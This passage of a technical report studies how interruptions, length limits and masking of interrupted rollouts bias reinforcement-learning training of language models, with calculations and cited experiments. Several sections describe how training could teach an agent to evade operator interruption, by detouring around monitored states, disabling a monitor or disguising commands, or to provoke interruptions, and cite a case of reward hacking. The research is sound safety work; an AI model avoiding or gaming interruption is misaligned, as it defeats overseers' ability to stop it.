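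Interruptions favor the short method only weakly at first. If the model uses each method half the time, GRPO with very large groups gives the long method an average advantage of +0.61 without interruptions and −0.09 with them. The second advantage is about a seventh the size of the first because, with interruptions, most rollouts score 0 whichever method they use.

When interruptions occur only in certain states, training favors routes around those states, such as the copy of the database in the earlier example. It also favors actions that keep the trigger from working, such as pressing the button in the corridor grid. An agent may take a long detour to avoid interruption. Suppose an operator stops half of all rollouts that pass through one state, and every step carries a 1% risk of interruption. If the detour doesn't affect the success rate, the agent scores higher by taking up to 68 extra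 steps to avoid that state.

### Early and late interruptions

Late interruptions affect only long methods, because short rollouts have already finished. If an operator stops half of all rollouts at step 10, the 50-step and 200-step methods both lose half their score, and the long one stays ahead. If the operator instead stops half of the rollouts that reach step 100, only the long method's score falls, from 0.9 to 0.45. That still beats the short method's 0.3, but the long method would fall behind if the operator stopped more than two-thirds of those rollouts. A length limit is the extreme case, in which every rollout that reaches a given step ends there.

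The timing of an interruption also determines which of the model's choices receive the low score. A stop at step 10 affects the advantages of the first 10 steps, and a stop at step 100 affects those of the first 100, even if most of those steps had nothing to do with the interruption.

If a model can still answer after an interruption, it has more finished work to draw on when the interruption comes later. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off the reasoning of already trained models at points from 10% to 90% of its full length and made them answer at once. Accuracy was generally higher when the cut came later. After early cuts, the models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long. But when the interruption brought new information that changed the problem, accuracy fell by up to 60% if the update came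 late. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show what models would learn from interruptions.

### Length limits change how models reason

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classifies truncation as a special case of rewarding short answers. The clearest test of truncation's effects is *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which varied the length limit and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. It trained three reasoning models with GRPO on 2,470 competition mathematics problems. The prompt stated the limit, and answers that exceeded it scored 0. It then tested the models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

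| Limit during training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,355 (56.8%) | 5,914 (65.7%) | 8,763 (85.6%) |
| 4,000 | 5,232 (58.2%) | 4,037 (64.0%) | 5,300 (83.5%) |
| 3,000 | 4,940 (57.1%) | 3,626 (62.6%) | 5,001 (83.3%) |
| 2,000 | 4,650 (56.9%) | 3,429 (61.7%) | 4,824 (82.7%) |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 3,574 (57.4%) | 3,370 (63.2%) | 4,494 (82.4%) |

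Every model wrote less after training with a lower limit, even though the limit no longer applied. This trend is better evidence of the limit's effect than the drop from the original model, because further training can change answer length by itself. For example, Liu, Yin and colleagues trained one vision-language model with two loss functions under otherwise identical settings. Its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, a variant that computes one importance weight per answer instead of one per token. The choice of training problems could also change whether answers grew or shrank.

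For each model, Hou and colleagues considered only the saved versions whose accuracy on older competition problems had dropped by no more than a tenth, and kept the one with the shortest answers. This makes the results in both columns look better than they otherwise would.

After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model still wrote 7,574 tokens on average for AIME 2024 competition problems, so it hadn't simply learned to stop at the limit. After the staged training, it used phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction much less often per thousand tokens, checked itself slightly less often, and used phrases that signal calculation slightly more often. The per-step calculation predicts this shift for checks that take more steps than they are worth.

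Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, studied how cutting off many rollouts at a token limit affects training. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per problem. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on nearly half the problems, mainly because they ran past the limit. Truncation also made the advantages noisier. On the 7-billion-parameter model before training, the average variance of the advantages was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000.

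With ordinary GRPO, the larger model's answers got shorter and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When Liu, Dong and colleagues divided by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of each group's, accuracy began to recover after about 100 updates, while answers became about as short as with ordinary GRPO. Loosening the upper clipping limit and removing groups with identical scores brought accuracy back to its original level or above. The larger model's average answer fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens and the smaller model's from 10,499 to 2,466, with higher accuracy on all five benchmarks.

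These changes restored accuracy but not the original answer length. They made the models better at scoring under the limit, so they improved optimization of the interrupted objective without reducing its influence on behavior. One change, removing groups with identical scores, did affect how far answers fell below the limit. Without it, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to easy problems, which came to dominate the batches and which the model could solve briefly.

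### A rate that rises during training

The 2016 definition requires the interruption probability to rise to 1, which doesn't harm Q-learning. GRPO's objective changes with the interruption rate q, so raising q during training makes the bias strongest at the end, just before developers release the model. In the example with two methods, the best method switches from the long one to the short one when the rate reaches 0.73% per step.

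A model that has almost stopped using the short method by then will be slow to return to it, as in the database example. A run could therefore end with the model still using the long method, even though the objective had favored the short one for many updates.

The 2016 schedules are also hard to transfer because q depends on what counts as a step. If each token counts as a step, a batch of 2,000 rollouts with 2,000 tokens each contains 4 million steps, and the logarithmic schedule with c′ = 1 would put q at 0.93 before the first update. If each update counts as a step, q would reach 0.81 after 200 updates.

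In the closest experimental analogue, shown in the last row of the table, Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages. A lower limit cuts off more rollouts, unless the model shortens its answers to match. All three models gave shorter answers with the staged limit than with an immediate limit of 2,000 tokens, by 1,076 tokens for the distilled model, 59 for DeepScaleR and 330 for QwQ. Accuracy was higher for the two small models and slightly lower for QwQ. Introducing the limit gradually thus didn't prevent it from influencing the models. But the staged models also went through several rounds of training, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

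### When an interrupted rollout can still score

A model can still earn the full reward after an interruption. In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ended a model's reasoning after 1,000 tokens by inserting the marker that closes it, then gave the model another 1,000 tokens to write a solution. A correct solution earned the normal reward, and the prompt didn't mention the limit. Because the marker is a forced token, this method resembles the 2016 scheme more closely than simply cutting off the output does.

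The models still reasoned less when the limit was gone. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 32.1% fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy fell from 41% to 35%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 14-billion-parameter coding model's token use fell from 17,815 to 11,145, with accuracy almost unchanged at 58.4%.

Xu and colleagues also tested combinations of the original mathematics model and the trained one, with one writing the reasoning and the other the solution. With 1,000 tokens for each part, the original model alone solved 4.8% of the AIME problems. This rose to 7.9% when the trained model wrote only the reasoning, 14.2% when it wrote only the solution, and 17.5% when it wrote both. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to answer from unfinished reasoning, and less from changing the reasoning before the interruption.

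It isn't clear why the models came to reason less. They may have learned to reach useful results sooner. But Xu and colleagues' gradient formula covers the whole response, and if that included the inserted marker, training on successful rollouts would also have taught the model to write the marker itself. After a second round of training with a limit of 3,000 reasoning tokens, accuracy on AIME fell by 0.4 to 2 points, depending on the limit at test time.

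Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, left inserted tokens out of the loss and varied the stopping point. They used limits of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens and didn't tell the model which one would apply. For every rollout, the model answered from the text up to each limit, and they weighted each score by the probability of that limit. Training therefore used the expected score over all four limits rather than the score at one randomly chosen limit.

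The probabilities used can change which method is best. Suppose a short method always finishes within 2,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time, while a long one gives no usable answer before 8,000 tokens but is then right 90% of the time. The scores below are an original calculation using the three sets of probabilities that Qi and colleagues tested.

| Stopping point | Short method | Long method |
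|---|---|---|
| Always 8,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Probability proportional to the limit | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| All four limits equally likely | 0.30 | 0.225 |

Qi and colleagues prove that, if the model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning, its expected score over random limits is never higher than its score at full length. They argue that raising the expected score should therefore also raise the full-length score. The example shows that this can fail, because when the limits are equally likely, the short method has the higher expected score but a much lower score at full length.

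Their experiments didn't show such a conflict. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with any of the three sets of probabilities beat one trained with GRPO at every limit, including 8,000 tokens. When they rewarded partial reasoning with probabilities proportional to the limits, and changed nothing else, the model's reasoning became clearly shorter than with GRPO. This comparison is cleaner than one with an untrained model because the GRPO model had the same training data and maximum length. Qi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better credit assignment, since scores at several points show which part of the reasoning led to the answer. Random stopping can help a model if the trainer scores its partial work, but it still shifts the model toward early answers. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that a fixed distribution of limits doesn't adapt as the model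 improves.

### Stopping rollouts that seem to be failing

An interruption takes away little reward if the rollout would have failed anyway. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a stopping rule on this idea in *ESPO*. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with a cap of 8,192 tokens, using PPO with a value network rather than group-normalized advantages.

At each token, the program measures how much less likely the sampled token was than the model's most likely token. It keeps a running average of this gap, scaled by the gap's typical size in recent batches. When the average exceeds a multiple of the value network's predicted reward, the program ends the rollout and gives it a score of −1, so a rollout with a higher predicted reward can contain more unlikely tokens before the program stops it. The program adjusts the multiple during training to stop about a quarter of rollouts.

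On AIME 2024, the larger model reached 46.3% with targeted early stopping, compared with 45.3% for PPO without early stopping, and used 22% fewer tokens in training. When Li and colleagues instead stopped rollouts at random at the same rate, accuracy was 42.4%, about three points below PPO without early stopping. The one-point gain over PPO is small, but the four-point gap between targeted and random stopping is stronger evidence that placement matters at a fixed frequency.

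Li and colleagues also let the smaller model's stopped rollouts continue, without training on the extra text, to see how they would have ended. On average, 2.7% of the rollouts in a batch met the stopping rule but would have been correct. If the program stopped a quarter of all rollouts, as intended, about one stop in nine was a mistake. The full length of the rollouts, including the text after the stopping point, stayed close to that under PPO, so early stopping doesn't always shorten a model's answers the way length limits did. Li and colleagues didn't report the full length under random stopping, which would have tested the per-step calculation more directly.

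ESPO's trigger depends on the model's own probabilities, so a model could in principle avoid interruptions by becoming more confident, whether or not it was right. Li and colleagues checked for this by tracking entropy, which fell more slowly than under PPO, and this is some evidence against such avoidance. The share of stopped rollouts wouldn't reveal it, because ESPO keeps adjusting its threshold to hold that share steady. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule is slow to catch a model that is confidently wrong.

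### What truncation can and cannot show

The truncation experiments show that within a few hundred updates of on-policy training, a model can change how it works in response to where its rollouts end, and that the change persists after the limit is removed. They provide less evidence about whether a model would learn to avoid an operator.

A model can avoid a length limit only by writing less. Some of its rollouts are usually short enough already, so training can reinforce them from the start. To avoid interruption by an operator, an agent might have to disable a monitor or disguise a command. Training can't reinforce such an action until the model has tried it, so this kind of avoidance could take much longer to appear than shorter outputs.

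A limit is also predictable, and the text usually doesn't mention it. Hou and colleagues stated their limit in the prompt, but Xu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues did not. An operator's interruption may come with a signal, such as a warning message, that the model could learn to recognize. A model trained only with unannounced cutoffs has had no chance to learn what such a signal means.

Plain truncation can't distinguish safely interruptible algorithms from others either, because even Q-learning would treat the limit as part of the environment and learn to finish in time, as with the boundary in Möhn's cart experiment. The experiments with an inserted marker partly avoid this problem because the program replaces one of the model's actions, but they didn't include an off-policy learner for comparison.

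None of these experiments gave the model an action that could prevent the interruption. Wu and colleagues did test announced interruptions, again without training, by telling models mid-reasoning to answer faster. The models sometimes gave up reasoning altogether, which accounted for over 90% of the new errors. Researchers studying learned avoidance would therefore have to measure how a model reacts to the signal before training, or they could mistake an existing reaction for a learned one.

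## Does masking interrupted rollouts remove the bias?

Masking doesn't remove the bias in general, and some masks reverse it. If the trainer scores interrupted rollouts as failures, the model can learn to avoid interruptions. If the trainer deletes them, the model can learn to seek interruptions, because interrupting a rollout that was going badly keeps it from being penalized. Deletion is harmless only if interruptions are unrelated to how well the rollouts were going. The coding examples and mask formulas below are original to this report.

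### Armstrong's counterexample

Deleting every episode that contains an interruption and training on the rest can go wrong, as Armstrong's counterexample shows. An agent chooses between options a and b. Option b is worth γ/2, where γ is the discount factor. Option a leads at random to a good ending worth 2/3 or to a bad one. It is worth γ/3 on average, as it would be if the two endings were equally likely and the bad one were worth nothing, so the agent should choose b.

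Now suppose an operator interrupts every episode that reaches the bad ending, and the trainer deletes those episodes. All the remaining episodes with option a have the good ending, so a appears to be worth 2γ/3. The agent switches to a, which is the worse option and the only one that leads to interruptions.

Interrupting less often doesn't necessarily help. With equally likely endings and an interruption probability of q at the bad one, option a appears to be worth

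$$\frac{2\gamma/3}{2-q}$$

which exceeds γ/2 once q is above 2/3. The bias doesn't shrink with more data either. And it affects Q-learning, which would have valued both options correctly from the full record as long as q stayed below 1. Here the deletion causes the bias, by making it look as if option a never ends badly.

### Two ways of solving a coding task

The same thing can happen to a coding agent that has to make a failing program pass its tests. It can patch the code, which works half the time and never triggers an interruption, or it can rebuild the project's software environment. In half of the rebuilds, the agent runs a command that a monitor flags as dangerous, and the monitor ends the rollout. The other half finish without interruption, and two-thirds of those pass the tests.

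Whether rebuilding is better than patching depends on what the interrupted rebuilds would have scored. Patching scores 0.50, and the table gives the average score of a rebuild under three assumptions about those scores.

| Interrupted rebuilds would have | True score without interruptions | Interrupted rollouts scored 0 | Interrupted rollouts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always failed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
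| Succeeded as often as the others | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always succeeded | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the interrupted rebuilds would all have failed, perhaps because the agent only tries dangerous commands when it is stuck, scoring them 0 is correct. Masking them instead teaches the agent to rebuild, so its true success rate falls toward one in three and the monitor has to stop half of its rollouts.

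If the monitor interrupts rollouts over a harmless command unrelated to success, deleting the interrupted rollouts gives the right answer. Scoring them 0 instead teaches the agent to avoid rebuilding, even though rebuilding works better.

In all three rows, the trainer records that half of the rebuilds ended early and two-thirds of the rest succeeded. No rule that uses only these records can be right in every row. The trainer would have to know or estimate how the interrupted rollouts would have ended.

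### Three masks

"Masking interrupted rollouts" can mean three procedures in GRPO. The trainer can mask only the forced tokens and keep the rest of the rollout, remove the whole rollout before normalization, or remove it after normalization, as in the earlier group of eight.

Let c be the probability that a rollout finishes without an interruption, and m the average score of the rollouts that do. If interrupted rollouts score 0, the average score on the prompt is cm. In very large groups, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its averaging over tokens or a KL penalty, the expected updates are:

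| What the trainer masks | Expected update |
|---|---|
| Forced tokens only | c∇m + m∇c |
| Whole rollouts, after computing group statistics | c∇m + (1 − c)m∇c |
| Whole rollouts, before computing group statistics | c∇m |

The ∇m term improves the rollouts that finish, while the ∇c term makes finishing more likely and so discourages whatever leads to interruptions. Masking only the forced tokens keeps the ∇c term in full, since it gives the gradient of the interrupted objective. Removing interrupted rollouts before normalization eliminates the ∇c term, and removing them afterwards multiplies it by 1 − c. If 10% of rollouts are interrupted, removing them after normalization therefore makes the ∇c term a tenth as large as it is with the forced-token mask.

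In the coding example, if the agent uses each method half the time, the expected gradient for the log-odds of rebuilding is −0.042 when the trainer masks only forced tokens. It is +0.010 when the trainer removes whole rollouts after normalization, and +0.028 when it removes them before normalization. Without interruptions, the correct value is −0.042 if the interrupted rebuilds would have failed and +0.042 if they would have succeeded as often as the others. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these updates but not their sign.

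A deleted rollout produces no update, so training can't directly reinforce the command that triggered the monitor. The bias toward interruption comes from the remaining rollouts. For example, an agent may be stuck and bound to fail whatever it does. If it keeps working until the end, its rollout gets a negative advantage, and training makes that behavior less likely. Triggering the monitor avoids this penalty because the trainer deletes the rollout. Since the probabilities of the agent's options add up to 1, triggering the monitor becomes more likely as the other options become less likely.

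### When deletion is harmless

Deletion before normalization preserves the ranking of the model's options if interruptions carry no information about the score. Write R⁰ for the score that a rollout would have earned without interruptions, and C for the event that it finishes. At every history h and for every next action a, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^0 \mid h, a, C] = \mathbb{E}[R^0 \mid h, a]$$

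For masking to remove the bias, the rollouts that finish after a given action must be as successful, on average, as all rollouts would have been after that action without interruptions. The 2017 proof about deleting single interrupted steps relies on a similar independence condition. The condition is stricter when whole rollouts are deleted, because it must hold for everything that happens up to the final score.

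The condition allows some options to be interrupted more often than others. In the middle row of the coding table, the monitor stops half of the rebuilds and none of the patches, but deletion still favors the better method.

Removing interrupted rollouts after normalization needs a stricter condition. It is reliably harmless only if every rollout on a prompt has the same chance of being interrupted, because it still discourages options that are often interrupted. Suppose rebuilding succeeds 90% of the time and patching 80%, and a monitor stops half of the rebuilds at random. If the agent uses each method half the time, removing interrupted rollouts before normalization pushes it toward rebuilding (a gradient of +0.017), while removing them after normalization pushes it toward patching (−0.009).

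A scheduler that cancels a randomly chosen tenth of all rollouts meets even the stricter condition. Stopping agents at random times usually meets neither. Suppose a method succeeds half the time, and takes 20 steps when it succeeds and 100 when it fails. With a 1% chance of interruption per step, 82% of the successes finish but only 37% of the failures do. Once the interrupted rollouts are deleted, the method appears to succeed 69% of the time.

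A monitor that looks for dangerous commands is even less likely to meet the condition, if agents try such commands mostly when easier approaches have failed. Infrastructure failures can violate it too. A hardware fault that crashes the sandbox is unrelated to the agent's work, but the agent's program can also crash the sandbox by using up all the memory.

### What happened when trainers deleted truncated rollouts

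The available experiments on language models masked rollouts that reached a length limit. They measured accuracy, length and stability, but not whether a model learned to avoid or provoke interruption by an operator. Several also tracked the share of rollouts that reached the limit, which is the closest available measure of how often a model's own behavior causes it to be cut off.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to Armstrong's example. It uses PPO, in which the value network's prediction replaces the group mean. Excluding truncated rollouts when training both the model and the value network therefore corresponds to deletion before normalization. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the value network is accurate, this procedure follows the gradient of the expected reward among completed rollouts. Their proof treats a whole response as one action, so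 the result may not hold when each token is treated as a separate action.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 512 rollouts per batch. When they deleted truncated rollouts from both networks' training, the reward of completed rollouts rose, but the share of truncated rollouts approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. On mathematics problems, truncation also rose and the overall reward fell.

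When Zhou and colleagues removed truncated rollouts only from the model's update and kept them for the value network, truncation was lower and overall reward was higher. This approach corresponds to masking after normalization, which keeps some pressure to finish. It was also more stable than using no filter, which led to repeated collapses in reward. But truncation still spiked near step 160, and they needed two further changes to the value network's training to make it stable.

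He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared the same two kinds of deletion in GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on groups of 16 rollouts with a limit of 8,000 tokens. In a closely related run without a mask, the limit truncated about 40% of answers at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer answers hit the limit, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. He, Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the objective into the probability of finishing (c in the formulas above) and the accuracy of finished answers (m).

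Deletion before normalization had the opposite effect. Accuracy on finished answers rose throughout, but the share of truncated answers also rose, and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. call this a form of reward hacking, meaning the model raised its measured reward without doing the task better. Masking after normalization gave results between those of deletion and no mask, as expected from the formulas.

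These two studies show that deletion can make a model reach its limit more often, but they don't show that it learned to do so to avoid failing. Longer reasoning may have made finished answers more accurate, and a trainer that ignores truncation does nothing to discourage length. Separating these explanations would require checking whether rollouts that were already going badly became especially likely to reach the limit.

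### Overlong filtering

Masking truncated rollouts became common practice through *DAPO* (2025), which calls it *overlong filtering*. Its developers had been giving truncated answers a punitive reward and worried that this penalized sound reasoning merely for being long. When they masked the loss of truncated answers instead, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

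They later added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until it reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 38% to 41%. (The two points before that came from a change to clipping.) The full recipe thus restores some of the pressure to finish that the mask removes. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by the practitioner kalomaze, says that many public implementations of DAPO leave out the length penalty and warns that masking may systematically distort training on hard problems.

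Later comparisons have given mixed results on whether overlong filtering helps. In the Skywork experiment, all three treatments reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit. Training without a mask also produced much shorter answers. In the related run, average length fell from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens at similar accuracy. The final Skywork recipe therefore used no mask.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared filtering out truncated answers with counting them as failures at each of four stages of mathematics training, which limited answers to 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did better when truncated answers counted as failures. The table gives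 the percentage accuracy after this last stage, under two limits on answer length during testing.

| Benchmark | Filtered, 32K test limit | Penalized, 32K test limit | Filtered, 64K test limit | Penalized, 64K test limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

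The penalty's advantage is small on the mathematics problems. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points between two models could easily be chance. The agreement across all four benchmarks is better evidence, as is the larger gap on the newer programming problems. Each stage also started from the best model of the previous stage, which had been trained with filtering, so the last comparison shows only the effect of a penalty applied after three stages of filtering.

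Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern in two 8-billion-parameter models. Filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less with a limit of 20,000. At the higher limit, the truncated answers that the mask removed were often repetitive text that would never have ended. At the lower limit, more of them were reasoning that needed more tokens.

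At the 20,000-token limit, models trained with filtering wrote longer answers than models trained without it, which fits the formulas. At 8,000 tokens, Liu, Liu and colleagues report that filtering made answers shorter, and they argue that it encourages concise answers there. The shorter answers are harder to explain, because masking removes the penalty for running over the limit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also report a benefit that the formulas don't capture. Without a mask, endless repetition made up a growing share of the instruction-tuned model's truncated answers as training went on. With the mask, this share fell and stayed low. They suggest that the mask helps the model learn when to end an answer, because training no longer treats unfinished reasoning as a mistake.

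### A partial mask

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a *conditional truncation mask*, which applies to only some truncated rollouts. It sets the advantage to zero for a randomly chosen share of the rollouts that reach the length limit, are correct or incomplete, and don't end in repetition. They check for repetition by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. They compute the group statistics before applying the mask, so this is a mask after normalization.

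In experiments on programming problems, masking more rollouts made answers lengthen faster and come closer to the length limit. Masking 30% of the qualifying rollouts had about the same effect on growth as masking all truncated ones. With complete masking, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped. The partial mask was more stable than complete masking or none, and ended with higher accuracy.

The repetition check excludes one group of rollouts that would probably have failed anyway. This brings the mask closer to the condition for harmless deletion. A similar check for an operator's interruptions would have to recognize rollouts that were already failing when the operator stepped in, which is much harder than spotting repeated text.

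The final recipe also outscored a DAPO baseline without the mask, 37.7% to 35.9% on LiveCodeBench, for a 4-billion-parameter model trained and tested with a 4,000-token limit. But Li, Huang and colleagues also changed the sampling temperature, so the mask may not account for the whole gain.

### Why the results disagree

The coding example suggests one reason filtering helps at low limits but not at high ones. At 8,000 tokens, many truncated answers would have been correct with more space, so scoring them 0 is misleading and removing them helps. At 20,000 or 32,000 tokens, more of the truncated answers would have failed however long they ran. For those answers the penalty is accurate, and masking them discards useful evidence.

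This doesn't explain why filtering helped AceReason at 8,000 tokens but not Skywork. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the large share of answers that were truncated at first, about 30%, which would have added noise to training. But Skywork's share was higher, at about 40%.

The two teams started from different models, used different problems, and may have used different masks. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe masking the whole sample without giving it a reward. This could mean they deleted the sample before normalization, but doing so raised truncation at Skywork. An experiment that varied only the position of the mask at each length limit would show how much the position matters.

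The apparent effect of deletion before normalization also depends on what is measured. Deletion looks successful if one measures only the accuracy of finished answers, but harmful if one counts truncated answers as wrong. With a limit high enough that few answers are truncated, it may look neutral, as it did at Skywork. A developer who tested only at such a limit would miss the rise in truncation during training.

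Filtering can also deliberately steer a model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes Group Filtered Policy Optimization, which samples a large group of answers, keeps only the shortest or most efficient ones, and computes advantages within that subset. It is meant to stop answers from growing longer. Long correct answers drop out of the update, so training never reinforces them. If an operator often interrupts long rollouts and a trainer then deletes them, they would unintentionally apply a similar filter.

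### Masks in agent training

Agents can run out of time as well as tokens, and some recipes mask both kinds of rollout. *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, from the training framework rLLM, describes DeepSWE, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-32B. The developers trained it with GRPO and a method they call *compact filtering*. According to rLLM's documentation, this method masks rollouts that exceed the length limit or time out, in order to save computation.

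Together AI reports that 200 steps of training raised DeepSWE's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 23% to 42%. The filter didn't prevent the agent from improving, but these figures don't show what the agent would have learned without the filter.

It's unclear whether timed-out rollouts should be deleted, because timeouts often depend on what the agent does. An agent causes its own timeout when it starts a test suite it can't finish or waits for a frozen program. If such rollouts tend to be failing already, deleting them removes the negative advantage they would have received and makes risky, slow commands look better than they are. But if the time limit mostly stops careful agents that would have succeeded, penalizing timeouts would discourage careful work. A developer could check which is more common by letting a sample of timed-out rollouts run to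 the end and scoring them.

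## Can importance weights or off-policy objectives remove the bias?

Importance weights can remove the bias if every rollout had some chance of not being interrupted and the trainer knows that chance. But they make training much noisier, and the noise grows without limit as the interruption probability approaches 1. Some off-policy losses need no weights, but they are reliable only in deterministic environments. Nobody appears to have tried either remedy on interrupted rollouts, so the formulas and examples that apply them to interruptions are original to this report.

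### Counting survivors more than once

When a trainer deletes interrupted rollouts, the remaining rollouts are an unrepresentative sample. If a monitor stops half of all attempts on a live database, the remaining data contain half as many such attempts as they should. The trainer can compensate by counting each remaining attempt twice. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting* and use it, for example, when some people are less likely than others to answer a survey.

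Let e(τ) be the probability that rollout τ escapes interruption. Under the 2016 scheme, this is the product of the chances of escaping at each step:

$$e(\tau) = \prod_t \big(1 - q\,I(h_t)\big)$$

If a rollout would occur with probability P(τ) without interruptions, it occurs and escapes with probability e(τ)P(τ). The trainer drops the interrupted rollouts and gives each survivor the weight 1/e(τ), which cancels the factor e(τ). For any quantity f(τ),

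$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\frac{C(\tau)}{e(\tau)}\, f(\tau)\Big] = \sum_\tau e(\tau)\,P(\tau)\,\frac{f(\tau)}{e(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_0\big[f(\tau)\big]$$

where C(τ) is 1 for a survivor and 0 for an interrupted rollout. If f is REINFORCE's update for one rollout, the right-hand side is the gradient of the uninterrupted objective. In the earlier database example, each surviving live attempt gets a weight of 2, and the expected gradients return to their uninterrupted values.

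Deleting interrupted rollouts without reweighting the rest is harmless only if interruptions are independent of the score. Importance weighting still works when an operator mostly interrupts rollouts that are going badly, as long as the trainer knows the chance of interruption after each history. In Armstrong's deleted-histories example, the few episodes that reach the bad ending without being interrupted get a weight of 1/(1 − q), where q is the chance of interruption, so the worse option no longer looks better.

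Weighting would also solve the problem in the earlier coding example, where we couldn't tell from the records how interrupted rebuilds would have ended. If the monitor let one in ten of the flagged rollouts continue, each one that continued would get a weight of 10, and the average score of a rebuild would be correct in all three cases.

The escape probability must be above zero for every rollout the model might produce. A hard length limit violates this condition because it interrupts every rollout that exceeds the limit. A monitor that always interrupts when triggered also violates it.

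The trainer must also know the probability q. In the 2016 scheme the designer sets q, but the trainer still needs a record of the button presses that had no effect. The operator has to accept that some presses will fail, which is easier in a sandbox than on a live system.

When interruptions come from crashes, timeouts or people using their own judgment, the trainer has to estimate the escape probability. If it assumes ê when the true value is e, the error multiplies the rollout's contribution by e/ê. For example, if an option's rollouts escaped a quarter of the time but the trainer assumed they escaped half the time, the option would appear to be worth half its real score.

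### The cost in noise

Suppose a task has three checkpoints, and an interruption takes effect at each with probability 0.5. A rollout passes all three uninterrupted with probability 1/8, so each uninterrupted rollout gets an importance weight of 8. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that all are interrupted is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. Another 39% of groups have only one uninterrupted rollout, which leaves the trainer no other to compare it with. Only about a quarter of groups contain the two or more that a group-relative method needs.

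The groups that remain are noisy. If the model succeeds half the time, a rollout's weighted score is 8 with probability 1/16 and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.5, but the variance is 3.75, compared with 0.25 without interruptions. Estimating the average score to the same precision would take 15 times as many rollouts.

Long tasks have the same problem even when interruptions are rare. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, an uninterrupted episode has a weight of 1.65 after 50 steps, 7.5 after 200, and 152 after 500.

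The 2016 definition of safe interruptibility makes this problem worse because it requires q, the probability of interruption at each checkpoint, to approach 1. At q = 0.9, a rollout that passes three checkpoints uninterrupted has a weight of 1,000, and 99% of groups of eight contain no such rollout. At q = 0.99, the weight is a million. Q-learning also needs the agent to escape interruption sometimes, but it never multiplies a reward by such a weight.

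A designer could let more rollouts escape interruption by deciding once per rollout whether interruptions will take effect. If one coin toss covers all three checkpoints, half of the rollouts escape, each with a weight of 2, and only 0.4% of groups of eight have no rollout that escapes. Orseau and Armstrong instead sample interruptions independently at each step. A designer could also hold q well below 1 during training and raise it to 1 afterwards, but this abandons the aim of an agent that obeys reliably while it is still learning.

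### Group means and standard deviations

GRPO compares each score with the group's mean, so the trainer has to decide how the weights affect the mean as well. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive a weighted update for other purposes:

$$g \propto \sum_i w_i\,(R_i - \bar R_w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i), \qquad \bar R_w = \frac{\sum_j w_j R_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

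Here w_i would be 1/e for a survivor and 0 for an interrupted rollout. If all the survivors have the same weight, it cancels from the mean, and the update points in the same direction as if the interrupted rollouts had been deleted before normalization. The weights matter when some survivors were more likely than others to escape interruption.

Suppose three rollouts in a group survive. Two passed no checkpoints, and one of these succeeded. The third passed all three checkpoints and failed. The table gives each rollout's contribution to the update, with the standard deviation weighted the same way as the mean.

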